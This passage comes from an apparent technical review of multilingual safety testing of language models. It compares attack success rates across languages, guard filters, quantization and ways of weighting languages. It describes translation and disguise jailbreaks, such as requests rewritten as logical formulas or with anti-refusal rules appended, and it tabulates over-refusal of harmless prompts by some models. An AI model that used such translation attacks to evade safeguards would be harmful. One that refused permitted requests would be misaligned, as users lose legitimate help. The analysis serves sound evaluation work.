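Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, and native speakers' ratings of the translations were just as weakly related to it. But a few mistranslations had very large effects. A prompt about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm was translated into Bengali as a question about how to warm a car up. It has one of the largest gaps in the dataset, with a $\tau$ of 8.2. Answering the Bengali question is arguably not a failure, so at least part of that gap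 comes from an error in the test.

Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top, but most of the evidence for a special weakness around theft comes from one prompt. Among the 100 largest gaps, 18 concern theft, and these average 4.0. At least eight of the 18 come from the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the average falls to about 2.1, roughly level with discrimination and misinformation.

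The formula can also create gaps itself, because it gives each prompt a single discrimination value $\alpha$ for all languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested that kind of assumption on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They fitted separate item response models for each language to answers from just over 100 language models. The difficulty ranking carried over moderately well, with an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages, but the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1.

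Suppose that the prompt in the earlier example has an $\alpha$ of 1 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, with no other difference between the languages. The model's chance of a safe reply falls from 95.3% to 81.8%. A formula that fixes $\alpha$ at 1 in both languages would need a gap of 1.5 to account for the drop. For a model with a robustness of −1, the same change in $\alpha$ would require a gap of only 0.5. The formula gives the prompt one gap for all models, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Dhar and colleagues studied right and wrong answers, and only in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so refusals may behave differently. Still, a tester should read a large $\tau$ as a reason to inspect a prompt, not as a measurement of how badly safety training has failed on it.

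Across the ten repeated replies, the same configuration gave both safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in high-resource languages. Testing only one reply per prompt is therefore less reliable in those three languages, and an attacker has more to gain by trying again.

### Predicting results in a new language

To test whether the formula generalizes across languages, Zhang and colleagues left out each language in turn, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the safety of replies in the omitted language. They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply received a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The formula averaged 0.875, compared with 0.701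 for a prediction based only on each configuration's overall safety rate.

So prompts that are hard to handle safely in nine languages tend to be hard in the tenth, and robust models tend to stay robust. The prompt-specific gaps, $\tau$, did not improve this score because they can't be estimated for a language without data. When the fitted data included every language, the gaps raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939 with a random fifth of the data held out, and from 0.807 to 0.834 with one developer's models held out at a time.

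The other simple predictions in the comparison relied on results from the missing language, so they could not do well. A fairer alternative would have combined each prompt's average in the other nine languages with each configuration's average, and it might have come close to 0.875.

AUC also measures only the order of the predictions. If every reply in a new language were somewhat less safe than predicted, the order and the AUC could stay the same while the predicted attack success rate was far too low. A developer could use the formula to choose which prompts to try first in Yoruba, but would still have to test in Yoruba to measure the attack success rate.

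### How far the English result extends

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so they provide less evidence than 61 independent results would. Changing the temperature barely altered a model's estimated robustness, while differences between models were about ten times as large. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 (37.5%), close to the 22 of 61 (36.1%) across all configurations. But the 95% interval is wider, at 18–61% compared with about 25–49% when all 61 are treated as independent. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because models from one developer probably share training data and methods.

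Outside the Grok family, English was the least safe of the ten languages in six of 45 configurations. If the least safe language were chosen at random, we would expect four or five. The study is therefore strong evidence about the Grok models it tested, but much weaker evidence that English is generally the least safe language.

When Zhang and colleagues refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The list of problem prompts varied more, and the 100 largest gaps for two different reference languages had about 55 entries in common on average. The choice of reference also affects the meaning of $\theta$, because $\delta$ is zero in the reference language. With English as the reference, a model's "general" robustness is strictly its robustness in English.

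The English result appeared again with XSafety, a second set of prompts translated with Google Translate. A quirk of the MultiJail translations is therefore a less likely cause, although the two sets were both written in English first.

Other studies have found that some models fail more in English, but often only with particular prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared English requests with their translations on two prompt sets, the first in 60 languages and the second in 44.

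| Attack success rate (%) | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: translated | WildGuard: English | WildGuard: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |

Llama was weaker in English than in translation on both sets, while Gemma's order reversed from one set to the other. The Llama result may not be robust either. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* used the same 200 HarmBench requests on the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B and found nearly the same English rate, 13.5%. But the average over nine other languages was 24%, compared with 5.3% for the translated prompts in the table. The languages, translations, judges and model versions all differ between the two studies, so we can't tell which of these differences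 reversed the result.

Disguising a request can also change which language looks safest. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to 6.0% of plain HarmBench requests in both English and Swahili, the highest rate among ten languages. Under an attack that combined rules against refusing with an added string of characters, its rate was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili. Qwen2.5-7B was safer in English on plain requests, but when the researchers rewrote requests as logical formulas, its rate was 80.0% in English and 12.0% in Swahili. A weak model may be unable to follow a complicated disguise in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues tested plain requests, so we can't tell from their count how often English would come last under attack.

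Other evidence goes against the English result, including for models from the same developers. On 47 plain requests from MultiJail, Marx and Dunaiski found the lowest harmful rate in English for all seven models they tested, including Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-V3. With so few prompts, a single reply moves a rate by two percentage points. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the newer Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and across four languages, so the earlier versions' weakness in English may not have lasted, at least relative to Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight systems on spoken requests in five languages and found unsafe replies to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the others.

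MultiJail also covers only ten languages, three of them low-resource. A model that fails most often in English among these ten could still fail more often in Amharic or Zulu.

English is therefore not always the safest language, even for plain requests. That it is safest remains a reasonable first guess for an untested model, because more of the evidence supports it. But a developer who relied on that guess for the Grok versions that answer without reasoning would have worked on Bengali, where 19% of replies were unsafe, before English, where 35% were.

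## How filters and settings change the result

A product can be far less safe in one language than in another even if its model behaves identically in both, because its filters may work better in one of them. Filters can also make up for a weak model. Testing the model without its filters can therefore give the wrong comparison of the product's safety in the two languages.

### Multiplying the chances

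To succeed against a product with two filters, a harmful request must pass the input filter, the model must then comply, and the reply must then pass the output filter. If $I$, $C$ and $O$ stand for these three events, the rate for the product is

$$\text{ASR} = P(I) \times P(C \mid I) \times P(O \mid I, C),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". In this invented example, the same model complies with 20% of the requests that reach it in either language:

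| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Request passes the input filter | 10% | 60% |
| Model then complies | 20% | 20% |
| Reply then passes the output filter | 30% | 80% |
| ASR of the product | 0.6% | 9.6% |

The product fails 16 times as often in the other language, although the model itself complies equally often in both. More safety training might halve the model's compliance in that language, which would cut the attack success rate there to 4.8%. Improving the input filter to its English standard would cut the rate to 1.6%.

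We can't fill in the formula with rates from separate tests of each layer, because layers can fail on the same requests. Suppose the input filter lets through 10 of 100 requests, and the model would answer 20 of the 100 without the filter. If the failures are unrelated, we expect about two requests to get past both. But if the vague wording that gets requests past the filter also gets them past the model, all ten could succeed. If the filter catches everything the model would have answered, none will. Separate rates of 10% and 20% are therefore compatible with any combined rate from 0% to 10%.

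*HaloGuard 2.0* shows how such overlap can arise. Its developers tested an early version of their output filter on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The filter flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one. The developers concluded that its decisions depended mostly on the request. An output filter like that adds little protection behind an input filter, because both will probably miss the same harmful requests.

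The developers then trained the output filter on matched pairs of replies, which raised its average score on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. It may still overlap with their input filter, because both use the same written policies and many of the output filter's training examples started from the input filter's prompts. The developers left testing the two together for later.

The developers run a weekly contest in which outsiders attack an AI agent with both filters switched on. Contestants have four days to submit attacks, and the developers spend the next three retraining the filters on the ones that worked. They count each successful attack against just one filter, so the results show which filter to retrain. The results don't give the chances in the formula, because they leave out attacks that only one filter missed. To measure those chances, a tester can run every request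 through the whole stack without blocking anything and record each filter's decision.

An output filter can also cut a reply off partway. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* reads the text as the model produces it and stops the reply when it detects harm, but the user may already have seen several harmful sentences. The judge then needs a rule for whether a truncated reply counts as a success. The English version of the filter learned from examples that marked where the harm began. The multilingual version's training examples had no such marks outside English, so we have less reason to trust it to stop at the right point in Korean or Thai.

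### Languages claimed and languages tested

Guard models vary widely in how many languages their developers say they cover. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, the guard model PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. The paper compares the two on PolyGuardPrompts, a test with about 1,700 conversations in each of 17 languages, so the comparison doesn't measure Qwen3Guard's performance in at least 102 of its claimed languages.

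*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the input filter, which the same company, Astroware AI, trained on 46 languages. The paper also uses PolyGuardPrompts to compare the filter with other multilingual guards. Ten of the 17 test languages are European languages other than English. None is from sub-Saharan Africa, although the filter's training data includes seven languages from that region, such as Hausa and Yoruba.

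Some of the untested languages also had weaker checks on their training data. The developers used a language model to check that each translated harmful request kept its original intent. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. For Hindi, they told the translation model to write only in Devanagari, so the guard may not cover the romanized Hindi that many people type. In Bangla, a change of script doubled another guard's miss rate.

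Developers usually summarise a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags, with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The layer formula uses the miss rate, and F1 is a poor substitute because it also depends on how common harmful items are in the test. A guard that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 90 if half the items are harmful, but only 47 if one in 20 is.

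Both HaloGuard papers also give error rates. The table shows the smaller of the two input filters and the multilingual output filter.

| (%) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ten other European languages | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
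| Arabic | 2.0 | 22.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Thai | 8.7 | 62.7 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 5.8 | 68.5 | 22.2 | 12.8 |

(For requests, *HaloGuard 1.0* labels the last two rows "Southeast Asian" and "Indic", but its overall averages match a test in which Thai and Hindi are the only languages in those groups.)

The output filter missed roughly 63 of 284 harmful replies in Hindi and 13 in English, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Its F1 scores range from 88.4 in Spanish to 64.2 in Hindi.

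If the two filters failed independently, 1.3% of harmful exchanges would get past both in Hindi, compared with 0.014% in English. Attacks would succeed over 90 times as often in Hindi, even if the model complied equally often in both languages. The true ratio could be very different, because the filters may share blind spots and the English miss rate for requests is based on a handful of prompts. But language gaps in two filters can multiply into a much larger gap in the deployed product.

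The results for replies probably overstate the output filter's performance. Its developers collected its mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts and generated new training examples from them. Its average miss rate on the same test then fell from 31.7% to 7.5%. The developers checked that their main multilingual dataset contained none of the test's exchanges, but training on examples modelled on the filter's mistakes would still raise its score. They also used PolyGuardPrompts to adjust the mix of training data for the input filter, so neither filter's result is independent of the people who built the product.

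In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard on only 13 languages in an attempt to cover 100. Both work for Repello AI, which makes the guard they tested. To choose the languages, they translated the MultiJail requests into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual text model. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then trained the guard on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, hoping this would also help with the other languages in the cluster.

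On six tests, the larger version of the guard had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that weren't in its training data, including Hausa, Sinhala and Pashto. In a separate experiment, a version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than one trained on Sindhi. This is good evidence that a guard trained to detect harm in one language can also detect it in a related one.

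The guard's results are weaker evidence about what people write in languages other than English, because machine translation produced both the training data and the tests in those languages. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring text, the larger version scored only 56.8. A guard can also miss many harmful requests and still have a high F1 score. The larger version scored 93.3 on MultiJail, but if every request in that set counts as harmful, false alarms are impossible and the score means that the guard missed about 13% of them. Bansal and Mishra give separate scores for only the 11 low-resource languages and a few larger ones, so most of the 100 languages have no published score.

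### Blocking harmless requests

Blocking every message in Devanagari would cut the attack success rate in Hindi to zero, and a filter can learn to do something similar by accident. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an input filter whose training data at first included translations of harmful prompts only. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A test that used only harmful Chinese requests would have missed this error and given the filter an excellent score.

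The developers responded by adding harmless prompts in every training language. This seems to have worked for some scripts. The filter flags about 22% of harmless requests in English and about the same share in Arabic and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean as a group, but it flags 68.5% in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai. Non-Latin script alone can't explain the higher rates, because Arabic and Chinese also use non-Latin scripts.

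*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to a shortage of training data and says that the Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples. But its own figures show larger shares for these languages (28.7% and 30.1%) than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) or the languages in Arabic script (27.7%). The cause remains unclear. A larger version of the filter, with five times as many parameters, still flagged 60.7% of harmless requests in Hindi and missed 9.3% of the harmful ones, more than the smaller version did.

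The gap between the share of harmful requests flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged is a better measure of whether a filter can tell them apart than the share of harmful requests caught. The smaller filter caught 94% of harmful requests in Hindi, but its gap was only 26 percentage points there, compared with 78 in English. The catch rate alone can mislead because a filter that flagged 68.5% of all messages at random would still catch 68.5% of the harmful ones.

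The harmless prompts must also be the same, or equally difficult, in each language. On the same test, the filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* had a lower false-alarm rate in European languages (16.2%) than in English (22.1%). But the paper compares its multilingual rates with an English rate of 4.3% from seven other benchmarks, which makes the European rate look almost four times as high as the English one.

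A model's own safety training can have the same side effect as a filter. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, from August 2026, tested four open models with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows how often each model refused prompts from the hardest set, which has 100 prompts per language.

| Harmless prompts refused (%) | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
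| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 37 | 53 | 46 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 17 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 10 |

Gemma's attack success rate on MultiJail was lower in Thai than in English, with unsafe replies to 3.5% of harmful requests compared with 5.4%. This may just reflect more refusals of everything, since Gemma also refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts in Thai. In Vietnamese, it did worse on both measures, giving unsafe replies to 8.3% of harmful requests and refusing 53% of harmless ones. Making the model more or less cautious in Vietnamese would improve one of those figures but worsen the other.

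Safety training can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. The researchers also compared each model with a copy from which other developers had removed most of its tendency to refuse, and had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful reply to each harmless prompt. The more often the altered copy won, the more safety training had reduced helpfulness. For Gemma, the altered copy's share of wins was on average 19.3 percentage points higher in the five other languages than in English, and for Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher. On the two easier sets of prompts, refusals explained little of this. Both versions usually answered, but the original tended to give less useful detail.

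Some of the difference came from longer replies. When the researchers compared only replies of similar length, the gaps fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points. They conclude that safety consistently places a greater burden on users of languages other than English, but the results clearly support this for only two of the four models. Llama's average gap was close to zero, and Qwen3's was about 10 points in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute Qwen3's smaller burden outside English to safeguards that often don't activate in other languages.

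Testers need two kinds of harmless prompt in each language. They need prompts that sound dangerous, to check whether a system can tell a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person, and ordinary prompts, to check whether it reacts to the language or script itself. On everyday instructions, Gemma's gap shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared, which suggests that most of the problem comes from how these models handle sensitive topics.

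### Number formats and other settings

A company can change the attack success rate by quantizing its model, even if the filters stay the same. Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits per number, commonly 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, but the rounding slightly changes its calculations and can change its replies.

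*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five quantization methods on three small models from 2024. The researchers sent each MultiJail request three times in each of English, Korean and Arabic, and a language model labelled every reply safe, unsafe or invalid. The table compares the original models with versions quantized with GPTQ, a 4-bit method.

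| Safe replies (%) | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 7B, 4-bit | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

Quantization lowered Qwen's share of safe replies in Arabic by nine points, but a company that tested the model only in English would have seen no effect on safety. The effect also depends on the quantization method. Two 8-bit methods that adjust the rounding while the model runs never changed a rate by more than four points in any of the three languages.

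Fewer safe replies don't necessarily mean more harmful ones, because some replies not counted as safe may be nonsense. The 4-bit Llama model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test in English fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so GPTQ may have damaged much more than its refusals. After quantization with another method, SmoothQuant, Gemma produced only irrelevant or meaningless text, and its share of safe replies on MultiJail fell to zero in all three languages. On two other English tests, automated classifiers gave the same model an attack success rate of 100%. A tester who saw only that figure would wrongly think that quantization had removed every safeguard.

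Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They used English data to estimate which weights matter most for safety and fairness, kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and reduced the rest with AWQ, another 4-bit method. Safe replies from Llama in Arabic rose from 24.7% with ordinary AWQ to 89.1%, far above the original model's 31.9%. That is surprising for a technique meant to preserve the original's behaviour, and other researchers should try to repeat the result. The weights average about 11 bits each, so the method saves roughly 30% of the memory instead of 75%.

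Llama 3.1 8B replies safely to between 15% and 89% of the same Arabic requests, depending on which of these versions is tested. A published rate for the model in Arabic means little unless the tester also reports the number format and quantization method.

### Refusals by the API and by the model

A tester who reaches a model through its developer's API often can't tell whether the API or the model blocked a request unless the API reports it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a safety index that distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The index combines five tests, and each model's score reflects the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, so blocking too much lowers a score less than blocking too little.

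Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs, where filters may be active. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what a determined attacker faces, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a closed model that scores higher than an open one may have better filters, better safety training or both.

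Separating filter blocks from model refusals helps in a multilingual test, but the model's share of refusals can differ between languages even when the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a tester sends 50 blatant and 50 subtle requests in English and in Kiswahili. The English filter blocks all the blatant requests, and the Kiswahili filter blocks nothing. In both languages, the model complies with 2% of the blatant requests and 20% of the subtle ones that reach it. The model then accounts for 40 of the 90 refusals in English and all 89 in Kiswahili.

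| | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach the model | 50 | 100 |
| Requests that the model complies with | 10 | 11 |
| Compliance among requests that reach it | 20% | 11% |

The model appears almost twice as compliant in English, although it treats every request the same way in both languages, because the English filter blocks the requests the model would easily have refused and only the harder ones reach it. To compare the model's own behaviour between languages, testers have to switch the filters off or compare only requests that reached the model in both languages. With a closed product, they can usually only do the second.

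### What to record about the stack

To repeat a test, another team needs to know what stood between the request and the reply:

| Part of the stack | What to record |
|---|---|
| Filters | Names and versions, whether they were active, the thresholds for blocking, and the rule for stopping a reply partway |
| Model | Exact version, number format and quantization method |
| Instructions | Full system prompt, the language it is in, and the chat template |
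| Inference engine | Name and version |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, maximum reply length and number of tries |
| Each attempt | The request as sent, including its script; the raw reply; and the decision of every layer |

Small omissions in the reported settings can matter. The main experiment in *Who Pays More for Safety?* used the same English system prompt for every language, telling the models to be "concise and accurate". Asking for concise replies could shorten harmful ones as well as harmless ones. The paper used each developer's recommended sampling settings or, where there were none, the defaults of its inference engine, vLLM. Defaults can change between releases, so a team repeating the work would need to know which version of vLLM was used. Participants in the joint government test ran the models in different inference environments, so an exercise run by several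 organisations needs a separate record of settings from each one.

For a closed product, a tester can't see most of these details, and the company may change a filter without announcing it. The tester can record the date, the API address and the exact wording of any error message, and can send the same small set of requests in each language at the start and end of the test. If many more of these requests succeed at the end in Hindi but not in English, the company may have changed a filter or the model during the test, and the tester shouldn't pool results from before and after the possible change.

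## How the choice of languages changes the result

A multilingual test produces one attack success rate for each language, and developers often combine these rates into a single figure. That figure depends on which languages the testers picked and how much each one counts.

### Averages and weights

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in four languages:

| | Attack success rate (%) | Share of traffic (%) |
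|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1 | 90 |
| Language B | 2 | 5 |
| Language C | 3 | 4 |
| Language D | 30 | 1 |

The plain average of the four rates is 9%, the average weighted by traffic is 1.4%, and the rate in the worst language is 30%. If $p_L$ is the rate in language $L$ and $w_L$ is its weight, both averages have the form

$$\sum_L w_L\, p_L, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_L w_L = 1.$$

The plain average gives each of the four languages a weight of one quarter. The traffic-weighted average uses each language's share of traffic as its weight: $0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 30 = 1.42$.

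The traffic-weighted average estimates the share of all harmful requests to the service that succeed, provided that harmful requests are split between languages in the same way as other traffic. A company needs this figure to estimate how many harmful replies its users get in total. It's a poor guide to how often speakers of language D get harmful replies, since they send 1% of the requests but get 21% of the harmful replies. It also gives the company little reason to help them, because halving the rate in language A would lower the average by 0.45 percentage points, compared with only 0.15 for language D.

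The 30% figure describes the risk for speakers of language D. It is also the minimum success rate for an attacker who translates each request into all four languages, and that rate would reach 36% if no request succeeded in more than one language. If attackers moved to language D until it made up 10% of the harmful requests and language A made up 81%, the weighted average would rise to 4.0% without any change to the model or its filters.

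The plain average is the expected rate in a language drawn at random from the list, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. It is also easy to change by adding or removing languages. Without language D, the average would be 2%, and with four more languages at 2% each, it would be 5.5%.

Pooling all the replies into one rate weights each language by its number of prompts. In the crowdsourced African benchmark from the GSMA and Zindi, Swahili and Hausa together make up 55% of the tests, according to tech.africa. A model that failed every Akan test and passed all the others would have a pooled attack success rate of 3.2%.

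The weight given to each language can decide which of two models looks safer. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, where higher scores are safer, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 0.65 to 0.56 in English but lost by 0.53 to 0.57 across all four languages. Those figures imply averages for Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese of about 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.57 for GPT-4o. If those three languages share the non-English traffic equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the safer choice only for a service with more than about half its traffic in English.

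Some developers publish an average and also flag languages in which a model scores poorly. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open-weight reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek translated its Chinese and English safety test into 50 commonly used languages, with 9,330 questions in all. The model earned 85.9% of the available safety points with DeepSeek's risk control system switched on and 74.2% without it. DeepSeek also labelled any language with a score below 60 as high-risk for that model. The label is useful because, with equal weights, as many as 17 of the 50 languages could score below 60 while the average stayed at 85.9%.

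### Why the highest measured rate is usually too high

The language with the highest measured rate has often had bad luck on top of whatever real weakness it has. If $\hat{p}_L$ is the measured rate and $p_L$ the true one, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_L \hat{p}_L\right] \ \ge\ \max_L p_L.$$

The bias is tiny when one language has a much higher attack success rate than the others. With 100 prompts per language, language D would rank worst nearly every time, and its measured rate would average 30%. The bias is larger when many languages have similar rates and each gets few prompts.

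In Gaikwad's test of 75 requests in five languages other than English, Swahili and Bengali had the highest attack success rate, 10.7%. If all five languages had the pooled rate of 9.3% as their true rate and their results were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 13%. The test therefore gives no reason to single out Swahili or Bengali, though it is evidence of a gap between English and the other languages.

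A tester can remove the bias by splitting the prompts at random, choosing the worst language with one half and measuring its rate with the other. The estimate is then fair for the chosen language, though a less precise one, and the tester may have chosen the wrong language. Another method keeps all the data but moves each rate towards the overall average $\bar{p}$:

$$\tilde{p}_L = \bar{p} + \frac{v}{v + s_L^2}\,(\hat{p}_L - \bar{p}).$$

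Here $v$ is the variance of the true rates between languages and $s_L^2$ is the variance due to chance in language $L$. Suppose the average is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 100 prompts per language, chance also contributes a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the fraction is one half and a measured rate of 20% is adjusted to 15%. The same adjustment would turn a measured 30% into 20%, which would dangerously understate the rate if the language really is an outlier. An extreme result therefore needs a retest with new prompts before it is adjusted.

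### Different models fail in different languages

The results in *How I Aligned Your Model* suggest that models are not all weakest in the same few languages, so testers can't concentrate on just a few. The table shows attack success rates for three open models on translated WildGuard prompts, including paraphrases.

| Attack success rate (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
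| English | 11.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Chinese | 12.2 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Arabic | 10.9 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| Bengali | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| Albanian | 5.1 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Bulgarian | 6.0 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| Croatian | 3.6 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| Mean of English and Chinese | 12.1 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| Mean of Albanian, Bulgarian and Croatian | 4.9 | 13.3 | 19.5 |

A team that tested only in English and Chinese would rank Llama as the least safe of the three models, but one that tested in the three Balkan languages would rank it as the safest by a wide margin, even if both teams measured accurately.

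Some of these rates also come from a skewed set of replies. Apertus got stuck in loops on most of the Amharic prompts, and the researchers scored only the usable responses. Its Amharic rate of 9.0% therefore covers only the prompts that got usable responses, which may differ from the others.

The attack success rate can be higher than in English for one language and lower for another, even when both are spoken in the same country. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language. Attacks on Qwen3 32B had a success rate 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English, and 12 points lower in Yoruba. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 12 points higher in Pidgin and 23 points lower in Yoruba. Averaging the two languages would make Qwen3 look almost as safe as it is in English, with a rate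 only 1.5 points higher.

The researchers attribute the Yoruba results for these two models to poor comprehension rather than good safeguards. They give the same explanation for Aya 101, which had a rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English and a comprehension score of only 0.28 out of 1. GPT-4o mini's rate instead rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. A tester would have found the weakness in Qwen3 by choosing Pidgin and the one in GPT-4o mini by choosing Yoruba.

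The amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict where a model will be most vulnerable. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has far more text online than Bengali. Attack success rates could differ by less than these refusal rates, because not every failure to refuse is a successful attack.

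### A test in 79 languages

Testing many more languages reduces the risk of missing the one where attacks succeed most often. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure is the share of requests that produced an unsafe reply after translation, among those the model answered safely in English.

In this invented example, a tester sends 100 requests in English and in Hausa:

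| | Unsafe in Hausa | Safe in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The ordinary attack success rates are 20% in English and 30% in Hausa. Of the 80 requests that failed in English, 16 succeeded in Hausa, so the conditional rate also happens to be 20%. It leaves out the 14 requests that succeeded in both languages, because an attacker had no need to translate those. It is therefore a good measure of what translation adds for someone whom the model has refused in English.

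The conditional rate also leaves out the six requests that succeeded only in English, so it can never show that a model is safer in Hausa. It can be well above zero even when language makes no difference. If a model gives unsafe replies at random to 10% of requests in every language, then about 10% of the requests it answered safely in English will succeed in Hausa. Repeating the English test on those requests would give a baseline, which on average would be no higher than the model's ordinary English rate.

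Migone found mean conditional rates between 21.9% and 44.4%. Randomness could explain only a small part of rates that high if a model is rarely unsafe in English, but it could explain more if the model is often unsafe in English.

The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that the odds of an unsafe reply (unsafe replies divided by safe ones) were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 30% of replies were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, between 41% and 45% would be unsafe in the other two families. Word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, made no meaningful difference.

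But the languages with the most unsafe replies also tended to have the most degenerate translations, which left the prompt broken. Migone reports that this confounds the shared ranking of languages. The two problems probably occur together because a shortage of text in a language harms both language models and translators. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that the quality of translations from Google Translate and NLLB, an open translation model, generally rises with the amount of text available in a language. A bad result in a Nilo-Saharan language may therefore reflect either weak safeguards in that language or garbled prompts.

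Broken translations are a weaker explanation for the differences between models, because every model received the same prompts. Migone found that these differences were statistically significant and remained after every control. This is good evidence that some models handle certain language families worse than other models do, but weaker evidence about which families are the most dangerous.

The study gives no stable ranking of the ten models. Migone calculated the conditional rate with three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the replies stayed the same. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models receive the same 100 requests in English, and model A answers all of them safely while model B answers only 60 safely.

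| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe after translation, among the 60 requests that both answered safely in English | 6 | 12 |
| Unsafe after translation, among the other 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Rate among each model's own safe English replies | 30% | 20% |
| Rate among the 60 shared requests | 10% | 20% |

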